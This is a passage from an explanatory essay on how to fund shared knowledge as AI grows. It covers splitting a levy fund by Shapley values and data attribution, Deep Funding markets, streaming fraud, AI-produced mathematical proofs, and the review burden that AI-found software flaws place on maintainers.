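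A newspaper that relied on the fund would also be under some pressure to criticize AI companies less, since it would earn more when they sold more. Mixing the levy with other income would reduce that pressure. Fixing the rate and the main recipients in law for several years at a time would also help, although it would make mistakes slower to correct. The two-cent fee for piano rolls lasted 69 years, so if the levy is a fixed payment rather than a percentage of revenue, the law should at least raise it with inflation.

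## How could a common fund be divided among contributors?

If a levy raised $290 million a year, someone would have to decide how much goes to Wikipedia, how much to the side-effects database, and how much to a programmer who fixes bugs in free software. A law could set a percentage for each kind of recipient, but someone would still have to divide the databases' share among them. The obvious rule is to pay each source for what it adds to AI answers, but that contribution is hard to measure, and contributors can game the measurement.

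### Why an answer is hard to trace

Music and film services pay for each use of a work, and *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) considers this as a model for paying websites. But it is harder to tell when an AI answer has used a particular page. A system that looks up pages while answering has a list of them, but it also relies on what it learned in training, which it does not store page by page.

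Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) show in *Under the Influence* how much sources can overlap. They trained a small language model on English Wikipedia, and it learned roughly 660 of the facts they tested, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with some that mentioned only one, and trained a second model on the rest. It still got about 60% of those facts right. The filter probably missed some sentences, but many facts clearly had no single source to pay.

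### Marginal contribution and the Shapley value

Payment by marginal contribution gives each source the value that would be lost if it alone disappeared. Suppose an answer is worth $60 to users if it draws only on source A, $40 if it draws only on source B, and $70 if it draws on both. Losing A would reduce the value from $70 to $40, so A receives $30. Losing B would reduce it to $60, so B receives $10. Neither source receives the remaining $30, because either one could have supplied that value without the other.

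The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the whole amount. It imagines adding the sources one at a time and averages what each adds over every possible order:

share of source i = average of [value with i and all earlier sources − value with the earlier sources alone]

With two sources there are two orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first | $60 | $10 |
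| B first | $30 | $40 |
| Average | $45 | $25 |

According to *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025), the Shapley value is the only rule that always pays out the full value, pays interchangeable sources equally, gives nothing to a source that never adds anything, and gives consistent results when a fund adds up payments for several answers.

The two rules differ most when sources are identical. If two websites carry the same explanation, worth $60 whether the system has one copy or both, removing either one loses no value. Marginal payment therefore gives each website nothing, while the Shapley value gives each $30.

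Neither rule depends on what the work cost. Shapley payments would give both websites a profit if each cost $25 to produce, even though the second added nothing to the answer. At $40 each, both would lose money, even though producing one of them was worthwhile.

### Splitting one source into several

Shapley payments also reward copying. If the owner of one of the identical websites registers a copy under another name, each of the three identical sources receives $20, so the owner collects $40 instead of $30. With ten registered copies, the owner would get about $55 of the $60. Marginal payment doesn't reward copying, because a source with a copy adds nothing. For the same reason, it pays nothing to two laboratories that independently reach the same result.

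A contributor can increase its share by registering under several names, even without copying any data. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives the example of two datasets that are useful only together, so each owner receives half. If one owner splits a dataset into two essential parts and registers them separately, there are three equal contributors and that owner collects two-thirds. The paper proves that no rule can give every registered name its exact Shapley share and also make splitting unprofitable in every case.

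Their remedy is to group sources that look alike and calculate one share for each group. In simulations, people who submitted copies or near-copies received 1.74 times what they would have received honestly under ordinary Shapley shares, and 0.96 times with grouping. But a fund that groups too readily will treat independent confirmation as copying. Grouping also can't detect an owner who divides a dataset into dissimilar parts, which *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls a "shell company attack". To detect that, the fund has to check who owns each part.

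A registration fee would help too. In the website example, a second listing earns the owner an extra $10, a third $5 and a fourth $3, so a $6 fee would make any listing after the second unprofitable. The same fee would also keep out an honest contributor whose work earned $5.

### How well attribution works

Data attribution means estimating how much each source affected a model's output. It is most practical for pages that a system looks up while answering. Even then, an exact Shapley calculation requires a value for every combination of pages, and ten pages have 1,024 combinations.

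Patel and colleagues avoid this by having a language model break the answer into key points and score how well each page supports each point. For each point, a set of pages is worth the highest score of any page in it. If page A scores 60 on a point and page B scores 40, they share the first 40 equally and A keeps the remaining 20, so A gets 40 and B gets 20. On one set of difficult questions, this method processed about 5% as much text as the full calculation, and its choice of relevant pages scored 0.88 for agreement with people's choices, where 1 is perfect.

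It did less well at ranking the pages by importance. Its reported correlation with full Shapley scores was just over 0.5, which means the two methods put roughly three in four pairs of pages in the same order. So a fund could identify the relevant pages fairly well but would often pay the wrong amounts for them. The basic method also gives no extra value to a second page that confirms the first, though Patel and colleagues suggest a way to extend it.

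Attribution to training data is much harder. The most direct test is to retrain the model without a source and see what changes. Calculating Shapley values this way requires retraining many times, which *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) calls infeasible for even moderately sized models. Most researchers therefore use influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a text by calculating how the model's internal settings respond to it.

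These estimates are starting to require less computation. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a method that ran about 100 times faster than a standard one on the largest models tested. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used four high-end chips to run attribution on models with up to 110 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. But they covered only 512 training passages, whereas developers train large models on trillions of words.

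Accuracy also seems to drop as the task grows. On a small model from 2019, Liu and colleagues' best scores had a correlation of 0.845 with the effects of actual retraining, again using only 512 passages. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effects of training on different parts of a much larger collection. For a model with 1.38 billion parameters, their method had a correlation of only about 0.17, the best of those they compared. It took 9.9 hours on one chip, while the strongest rivals needed 52 to 116 hours, according to partly extrapolated figures. The two tests differ in other ways, but a correlation of 0.17 is far too low to determine how much each contributor should be paid.

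A text can also influence a model's answer without stating the fact in it. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported certain facts and studied the facts their models then lost. Of the ten texts rated most influential for each lost fact, at most 35% on average mentioned both halves of it, such as Paris and France. With one method on the Wikipedia model, 66% mentioned only one half, and 22%, including some of the same texts, were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Those texts may have affected the model, but few people would want to pay for them. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to unfair compensation. Their models were tiny by current standards, yet the project took 1,730 hours of chip time, including training and failed runs.

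AI companies also control the model that the fund has to measure. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) found in *FU-AUTHOR* that a developer's ordinary training choices could cut authors' attribution-based pay by up to 62.5% in a small model.

For now, a fund could use attribution to divide payments for pages that an AI system looks up, provided it audits the results. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, Chaimanowong (2026) considers Shapley payments for training data practical only among a few major data providers. A fund might use Shapley values to compare large archives, but not to pay individual authors.

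### Use, cost or equal shares

Suppose a fund has $600,000 for three recipients. "Uses" are AI answers that draw on their work:

| Recipient | Uses | Cost of the work | Payment by use | Payment by cost | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health website | 960,000 | $200,000 | $576,000 | $120,000 | $200,000 |
| Laboratory that reports a failed drug trial | 10,000 | $700,000 | $6,000 | $420,000 | $200,000 |
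| Maintainer of medical software | 30,000 | $100,000 | $18,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 |

Payment by use gives the website nearly three times its costs and the other two almost nothing. It rewards work that people want without anyone having to judge quality, but like advertising, it pays according to popularity, which is a poor guide to value.

Payment by cost covers 60% of each contributor's spending. This suits expensive work with few users, but it also pays for expensive work with no use. Recipients also have a reason to exaggerate their costs. If the laboratory claimed an extra $100,000, its payment would rise by about $16,000 at the others' expense. The fund would need auditors, and someone would still have to decide whether the trial was worth running.

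Equal shares are the cheapest to administer. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) points out that they ignore differences in usefulness. They also reward contributors for splitting up, since the website could register as two sites and collect $300,000. Equal shares make most sense as a small basic grant for organisations that have already passed a check.

Experts can weigh factors that the other rules miss, but they have the same weaknesses here as in peer review, and an AI fund might have millions of applicants. Experts would do better to set the budget for each field and judge a limited number of large or unusual cases.

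### Work that is essential but rarely used

The failed trial might save four other laboratories $500,000 each, or $2 million in total, by steering them away from the same drug. But once those laboratories have read the result, hardly anyone has a reason to ask about it again. Attribution would miss most of this benefit because it measures what a source adds to an answer, not what a reader avoids doing afterwards.

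Maintenance has a similar problem, because an answer about a drug looks the same whether somebody checked the database last week or the entry just happens to still be correct.

Chan's keystone-topic compensation would direct money to information that other sources depend on, but a fund would still need a way to set the amounts. For maintenance, the fund could pay for readiness through multi-year contracts, much as a town pays for a fire station even in a year without fires. For negative results, it could pay a standard fee for a complete report of any properly conducted trial. The fee need only cover writing the report, perhaps $5,000, because the laboratory has already run the trial for its own reasons. A fee that covered the whole trial would encourage laboratories to test drugs that nobody expects to work.

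### Deep Funding

Deep Funding, an idea from Vitalik Buterin, tries to apply a small amount of expert judgement to many projects. It divides the credit for one piece of software among the packages it relies on, rather than estimating how much each project has done for humanity. AI models propose the divisions and a human jury checks a sample, according to Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026).

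In a trial in late 2025, experts made about 700 comparisons among 45 software projects, and builders of AI models competed to predict their judgements. The winning entry, out of 30, determined how the money was divided. Gitcoin then approved $350,000 for a larger round with 98 projects, described in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. Traders, including people who run AI models, bet in a prediction market on how a jury would judge each project, and the market prices set the payments.

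The round's organisers illustrate this with a project that has a weight of 10% and so earns $35,000. If the market puts its originality at 80%, it keeps $28,000 and the packages it relies on share the other $7,000. This method could pay the maintainer of a small package that no user has heard of, which payment by use rarely does. It suits software because programs list the packages they need, whereas an AI answer doesn't come with a list of the studies behind it.

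Expert judgement remains scarce. *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports that collecting roughly 650 comparisons from 45 jurors took about nine months. When the organisers published their update, the larger round had about 200 comparisons between its main projects, which can form 4,753 pairs. Jurors had no incentive beyond recognition, and a committee of three decided which judgements counted. One competitor, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, expected noisy results because there were few public data and jurors did not always agree. More AI cannot fix this, because the models learn to predict the jurors' judgements, and accurate models will overrate famous projects if the jurors do.

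The organisers argue that anyone who pushes up a project's price will lose money to better-informed traders, but that loss may be too small to deter manipulation. Suppose the project above buys 5,000 tokens at an average of 90 cents to raise its originality score to 100%, and the jury later values them at 80 cents. The project loses $500 on the tokens but keeps an extra $7,000 of the grant, unless other traders push the price back down in time. The organisers acknowledge that prices swing wildly when the market has too little money in it and barely move when it has too much.

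### Faked use

When people can produce works cheaply and earn money for each play, some fake the plays, as has happened in music streaming. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, but up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudsters upload tracks and run programs that play them. AI lets them spread the plays over thousands of songs so that none looks suspiciously popular.

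When a service divides a fixed pool by number of plays, each fake play takes money from real musicians. If AI tracks make up 2% of streams and 85% of those streams are fake, the fake streams take $1.7 million from a $100 million pool unless the service catches them. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which reduces how often real people play them but doesn't stop a bot programmed to play specific tracks.

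A fund that pays by use would attract the same fraud, with generated web pages in place of songs and automated questions in place of plays. Suppose 10,000 people each pay $20 a month for a chatbot and a 1% levy puts $2,000 into the fund. If each person asks 100 questions, one more subscriber could direct about half the fund to their own pages by running a program that asks a million questions.

The fund could prevent this by dividing each subscriber's 20 cents only among the sources that subscriber uses. The fraudster would then control only 20 cents, however many questions the program asked. This rule gives equal weight to people who ask one question and people who ask hundreds, which seems acceptable because it removes most of the profit from fraud. The rule doesn't work for free chatbots, whose users pay nothing in, so for those the fund would have to rely on surveys or samples of verified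 people.

### Rewarding human work without an AI detector

A fund could try to exclude AI-generated work, but detectors make mistakes and people can edit work to evade them. Chaimanowong proposes that a platform pay the same bonus for every work whose revenue passes a threshold, including AI-generated work. The platform would not need to know how any work was made.

The bonus favours human work because the model assumes that creators who work by hand bear a cost and produce what they intended, while those who use AI bear no cost but get a random draw from whatever the AI tends to produce. AI therefore oversupplies some parts of the market and leaves others undersupplied, and each work in the undersupplied parts earns more.

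Suppose a drawing in a neglected style earns $14 and costs $10 to make by hand, for a profit of $4. An AI drawing earns $6 on average, so the artist uses AI. Now the platform adds a $3 bonus for any drawing that earns at least $12. The handmade drawing qualifies, and its profit rises to $7. If one AI drawing in ten qualifies, the average return from AI rises only to $6.30, so the artist draws by hand. AI work never disappears in the model, because as more artists draw by hand, drawings in that style earn less, until the two methods pay equally well.

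In one simulation with a poorly trained AI, the bonus raised the platform's profit from 0.781 to 0.806, on a scale where 0.9 is the maximum. A lower threshold brought in more revenue but cost so much in bonuses that profit fell to 0.789. The gain was larger over ten rounds in which the AI learned from the platform's own content, with the best bonus tested raising total profit by about 8%. Without a bonus, the AI drifted towards a blend of the two main tastes, and few people wanted that blend. But if the AI already matches people's tastes well, the platform earns the most by paying no bonus.

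The model's weakest assumption is that people who use AI cannot direct it toward a particular style. It leaves out users who put effort into steering and editing the results, and they could target the neglected styles and collect the bonus as easily as an artist could. Fraudsters could also buy enough fake plays to pass the threshold. The scheme best suits pictures, music and other work with paying audiences, because work that earns no revenue, such as a failed drug trial, would never qualify.

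## Does cheaper discovery by AI remove the need for shared funding?

Levies, grants and prizes exist because knowledge often costs more to produce than its producer can earn by selling it. If AI cuts that cost far enough, sales might cover it, and nobody would have to argue about how to divide a fund. The cost of some discoveries in mathematics has already fallen that far. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in a large release of proofs in October 2026 took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. But cheaper discovery also makes more ambitious projects feasible, and much of the work after a discovery still takes people's time.

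### Which projects stop needing help

The side-effects database is worth $2 million to its users, and a seller charging one price can collect at most $1 million. It therefore needs shared funding when its fixed cost lies between those figures. Suppose AI cuts the cost of every project with this value to a tenth:

| Cost before | Outcome before | Cost after | Outcome after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | A seller builds it | $50,000 | A seller builds it |
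| $1.5 million | Needs shared funding | $150,000 | A seller builds it |
| $15 million | Not worth building | $1.5 million | Needs shared funding |
| $30 million | Not worth building | $3 million | Not worth building |

Whether the total need for shared funding rises or falls depends on how many projects there are of each kind. If 100 projects used to cost $1.5 million each and 40 used to cost $15 million each, the bill for shared funding falls from $150 million to $60 million. If there are 300 of the $15 million projects instead of 40, the bill rises to $450 million. It is hard to know which case is more realistic, because people rarely draw up budgets for projects that are far too expensive to fund.

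A tenfold fall in the cost of a whole project is also optimistic, since AI helps with some tasks much more than others. If it makes a share s of the work k times cheaper, a project that used to cost F now costs

F × (1 − s + s/k)

Suppose $900,000 of the database's $1.5 million goes on reading and summarising published reports, and AI does this for a tenth of the price. The total falls to $690,000, which a seller can recover. If that work accounts for only $300,000 and the rest pays doctors to check the entries, the total falls only to $1.23 million, and the database still needs shared funding.

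*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined how 1,819 scientists used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages, though message counts don't measure time saved. Liao, Shan and Chatterji caution that speeding up some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks stay slow. All three work for OpenAI or are paid by it.

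Even when a seller can cover the cost, half the potential users go without at a price of $2. At a fixed cost of $150,000, free provision is better unless each dollar of tax costs society more than $4.33. At a fixed cost of $1.5 million, that limit was $1.33. Cheaper production therefore weakens the argument that useful work will go undone without public funding, but strengthens the argument for making the work free.

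Competition might achieve some of this without a subsidy. If a rival could build the same database for $150,000, the seller might cut its price to 16 cents to keep rivals out. That price would cover its cost and turn away only about 4% of users. But a rival that expected a price war might stay out even if the seller kept charging $2.

### Proofs as advertising

*Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems on 6 October 2026. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Anyone can read the proofs for free. Universities have traditionally paid for theorems by bundling research with teaching. AI companies have found a way to bundle them with advertising, because a proof of a famous conjecture promotes the model that found it.

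Reputation can fund results that have almost no commercial value. Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions. The hypothesis held that the time needed grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), where c is a fixed number above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog that Fortnow co-writes, explains that OpenAI's algorithm replaces cn with an exponent that grows no faster than a constant times

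n × log log n ÷ √(log n)

This eventually falls below cⁿ for any c > 1, but very slowly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent is about 0.97n for a million variables and still 0.84n for a trillion. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the method that practical solvers already use. A software company would therefore have had little reason to buy the algorithm.

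The models solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave them. If each failure used as much computing as a success, each solved problem took more than 30 hours of ChatGPT Pro instead of three. That is still very cheap compared with a mathematician's salary. Building the model costs more, and investors and customers pay for that because they expect the model to do other things as well.

This way of funding knowledge favours well-known problems whose solutions are easy to verify. An accurate entry on an old drug's side effects, a failed trial or a year of bug fixes will not make headlines. Even in mathematics, the next 300 proofs will probably attract less attention than the first 300. A company can also stop publishing whenever secrecy is worth more to it than publicity, so universities would be unwise to cut their mathematics departments because of these gifts.

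### Two refutations at once

OpenAI and Anthropic announced their refutations on the same day. If either would have published anyway, the other's work made the answer available a few hours sooner at most. This is wasteful in the same way as two teams building the same database, although the computing may have cost little. The greater waste is of experts' time, since they now have two long papers to understand instead of one.

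A second proof can still serve as a useful check. If each of two papers has a 5% chance of containing a fatal error, and the errors are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 400. But Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, has already removed most of that risk. The remaining risk is that the statement Lean checked differs from the one in the paper. For example, OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper does, although the weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis.

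Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that AI models wrote Anthropic's Lean proof, other copies of the same models reviewed it, and AI models also compared it with the printed version. Copies of one model may overlook the same mistake, so it would be better for another company's model or a human expert to make that comparison.

Duplicate work is most useful when it does something different. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a follow-up proof, aiming for simplicity rather than the fastest algorithm. A funder would probably get more from another paper like those than from a third independent refutation.

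Racing can also damage relations between researchers. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, spent almost a year on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. In an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Buckmaster says they then heard rumours, contacted OpenAI and found that its team was attacking a related problem in much the same way. They hurried out their results, and the next day OpenAI announced its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Fortune (2026) called the story acrimonious.

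According to Scientific American, OpenAI's proof relied on an approach called forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed earlier. Discovery by AI can therefore be a spillover from years of human research, and its low price doesn't include the cost of that research. Companies could avoid some duplication by announcing which problems they are working on, but their rivals would then know where to look.

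### Checking and understanding

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. Its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. If three reviewers spend ten hours each on a paper, the increase adds about 26,000 hours of reviewing. The STOC 2027 programme committee says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It now limits each author to five submissions and requires a video explaining each one.

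Universities have a similar problem when they hire. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a statement in which a group of theory faculty ask hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and to test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. This would give researchers less reason to produce papers that nobody has time to read.

It is possible to check every step of a proof without understanding it. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) describes how Fortnow, as a student in 1985, spent many hours checking a manuscript. When he began to present the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, but Fortnow had none to offer.

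Someone who only needs to know whether a conjecture is true can rely on a proof checked in Lean. Understanding the proof matters to people who want to use its method elsewhere or find out what else has changed. For example, many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so somebody now has to work out which of them still hold without it.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them. Novaknown reports that three complexity theorists are doing this for the refutation without pay. Henry Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that an AI proof in his field starts where his 2016 paper left off. He presumes the proof is correct but needs time to digest it.

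OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics, have committed $15 million in money and other resources to evaluating AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). OpenAI's collection then held 719 manuscripts, after three withdrawals. Divided among them, the whole sum would be about $21,000 each, probably far more than the cost of the computing that produced them. AI can also explain difficult steps and rewrite bad papers, so the cost of understanding should fall too, though perhaps not as fast as the cost of finding proofs.

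### Finding flaws and fixing them

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, uses AI to search widely used software for security flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings in open-source software and marked 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In the previous eight weeks, it had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes.

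Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 flaws is too harsh, because Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about most of the flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported but that were not marked as fixed, which means maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the count leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, has found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of recorded fixes.

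Still, human review is holding up the process. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Human judgement is hard to skip, because Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity had also warned that the longer Anthropic held on to a flaw, the more likely someone else was to find it. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600.

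Anthropic now also offers free scans whose results go to maintainers without human review. This is faster, but it moves the work of checking from a large company to projects that often rely on volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, and had not yet assessed the other nine. If each report takes four hours to assess, all 34 take 17 working days.

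The scans are optional, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends them only for projects that can keep up with the serious reports they already get. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

Companies could pay maintainers to assess each report. At $200 a report, assessing all 37,966 findings would cost about $7.6 million, and a company would have a reason to filter out bad reports before sending them. Sales can also fund repairs. *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes a service that the software company Red Hat offers its customers. But a neglected package with few paying users would still need a public or shared fund.

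### Facts that somebody has to observe

An AI model can find a proof by computation alone, but it can't discover a drug's side effects if nobody has recorded what happened to the patients. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, make this distinction to explain why the OpenAI Foundation is giving more than $125 million for open scientific datasets. They expect many of the remaining breakthroughs in medicine to require new observations as well as better models. They also say some very valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them, which is essentially Nelson's argument from 1959.

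One of the grants will fund open data on how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules, so that AI models can learn to predict it. This could make drug development cheaper, since about 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials. Better AI can extract more from such data, which makes the data more valuable. If a dataset costs $5 million and AI raises its value from $4 million to $12 million, it becomes worth funding even though collecting it is no cheaper.

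### Paying twice for the same answer

Suppose a coding assistant uses $5 of computing to fix an obscure bug, and 10,000 programmers run into the same bug. If each has an assistant solve it privately, the total cost is $50,000. If the first programmer publishes the solution, the others can look it up for almost nothing.

An AI company could avoid some of this repetition by storing the solution or training its next model on it. In *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026*, Vincent and Pham argue that users of coding assistants indirectly help one another in this way. But a rival's users would have to pay for the solution again, and the first company might keep the savings.

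Publishing a solution also costs money. If checking it and removing private details takes $20 of someone's time, publishing is worthwhile only if it saves more than four people the $5. Most answers would not reach that threshold. An AI company is well placed to identify those that would, because it can see when many users ask for the same thing.

Publishing whole conversations would be unsafe because they may contain an employer's code or a patient's history. Even without a person's name, a rare disease and a small town can together identify someone. It would be better for the assistant to draft a short, general account of the problem and its solution, which the user could edit, approve or refuse to publish. Many people want a firm promise of privacy before they use AI on unpublished work. When STOC offered automated feedback to authors submitting papers to its 2026 conference, it promised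 not to store the papers or train a model on them.

Published answers also need quality control, because other people and AI systems will reuse any mistakes in them. Suppose a correct answer saves a programmer $5 and a wrong one wastes $50 of their time. Publishing then does more harm than good if more than about 9% of the answers are wrong. For software, each answer could include a test anyone can run and state which version of the program it covers. Medical answers would need expert review and regular updates, which would make them much more expensive to publish.

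### A public good that a company can withdraw

Vincent and Pham go further and argue that AI models themselves now work rather like public goods. People's questions and corrections help improve a model, which anyone can use cheaply or for free. But a company owns the model and can shut people out, so Vincent and Pham call it a "subsidized club good". They also call the situation a "quasi-enclosure", a term from the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, because knowledge that people used to share in public now goes into private collections, although the public still benefits for now.

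Vincent and Pham distinguish the effort people put into producing knowledge from how much of the result becomes public. AI may well have increased the effort, because people can now fix problems they could not solve before. But if the fixes stay on company servers, the public depends on those companies to keep access affordable. They imagine a company replacing a $200-a-month plan with $100,000-a-month packages for employers who want to replace their workers.

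Competition makes this less likely. A company that raised its price so steeply would lose customers to rivals and to open models, which anyone can download. The files that make up a model are non-rival, but running it uses chips and electricity that nobody else can use at the same time. The ideal price of an answer is therefore above zero, and a higher price is not necessarily an enclosure. The danger is greater if only one or two companies have models good enough for a task, or if all the companies cut their subsidies at once.

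OpenAI's programme for academics shows that the subsidies can be generous but that the company controls them. In July 2026 it offered 100,000 researchers free access to its best models. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 researchers, and a lottery for the first 10,000 places. In November the company raised the planned total to 200,000, according to OpenAI's *Science*. Researchers without a place are not entitled to one, and OpenAI could end the programme at any time.

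### Public models and public computing

Keller wants governments to fund AI models and computing, and to run them in the public interest, because a few companies could otherwise control access to much of what people know. Public systems could also work on problems that bring little publicity, and outside researchers could inspect how they were built.

Governments have begun to do this on a modest scale. In 2024, India approved about $1.25 billion over five years for its IndiaAI Mission, much of it for shared computing. In 2025, the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia committed $152 million to open models for science, and Swiss public institutions released an open language model called Apertus. That year the European Commission also announced a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres, which it hopes will attract private money.

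Matching the leading companies would cost far more than most of these programmes can spend. The American sum is less than a sixth of the $1 billion that the most expensive training runs may cost, and a model can fall behind within a year. A government that chose what the model learned could also use it for propaganda, so a public model would need the same protection from politicians as a public broadcaster.

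Paying for access to AI is cheaper. A year's access for 200,000 researchers, at $200 a month each, would cost $480 million, or about 1% of the budget of the National Institutes of Health, and a buyer that large could probably get a discount. A government could spend part of the money on computing centres that run open models, which would stay available if a company withdrew its own. It could spend the rest on contracts with AI companies that fix prices for several years and guarantee researchers the right to publish what they find.
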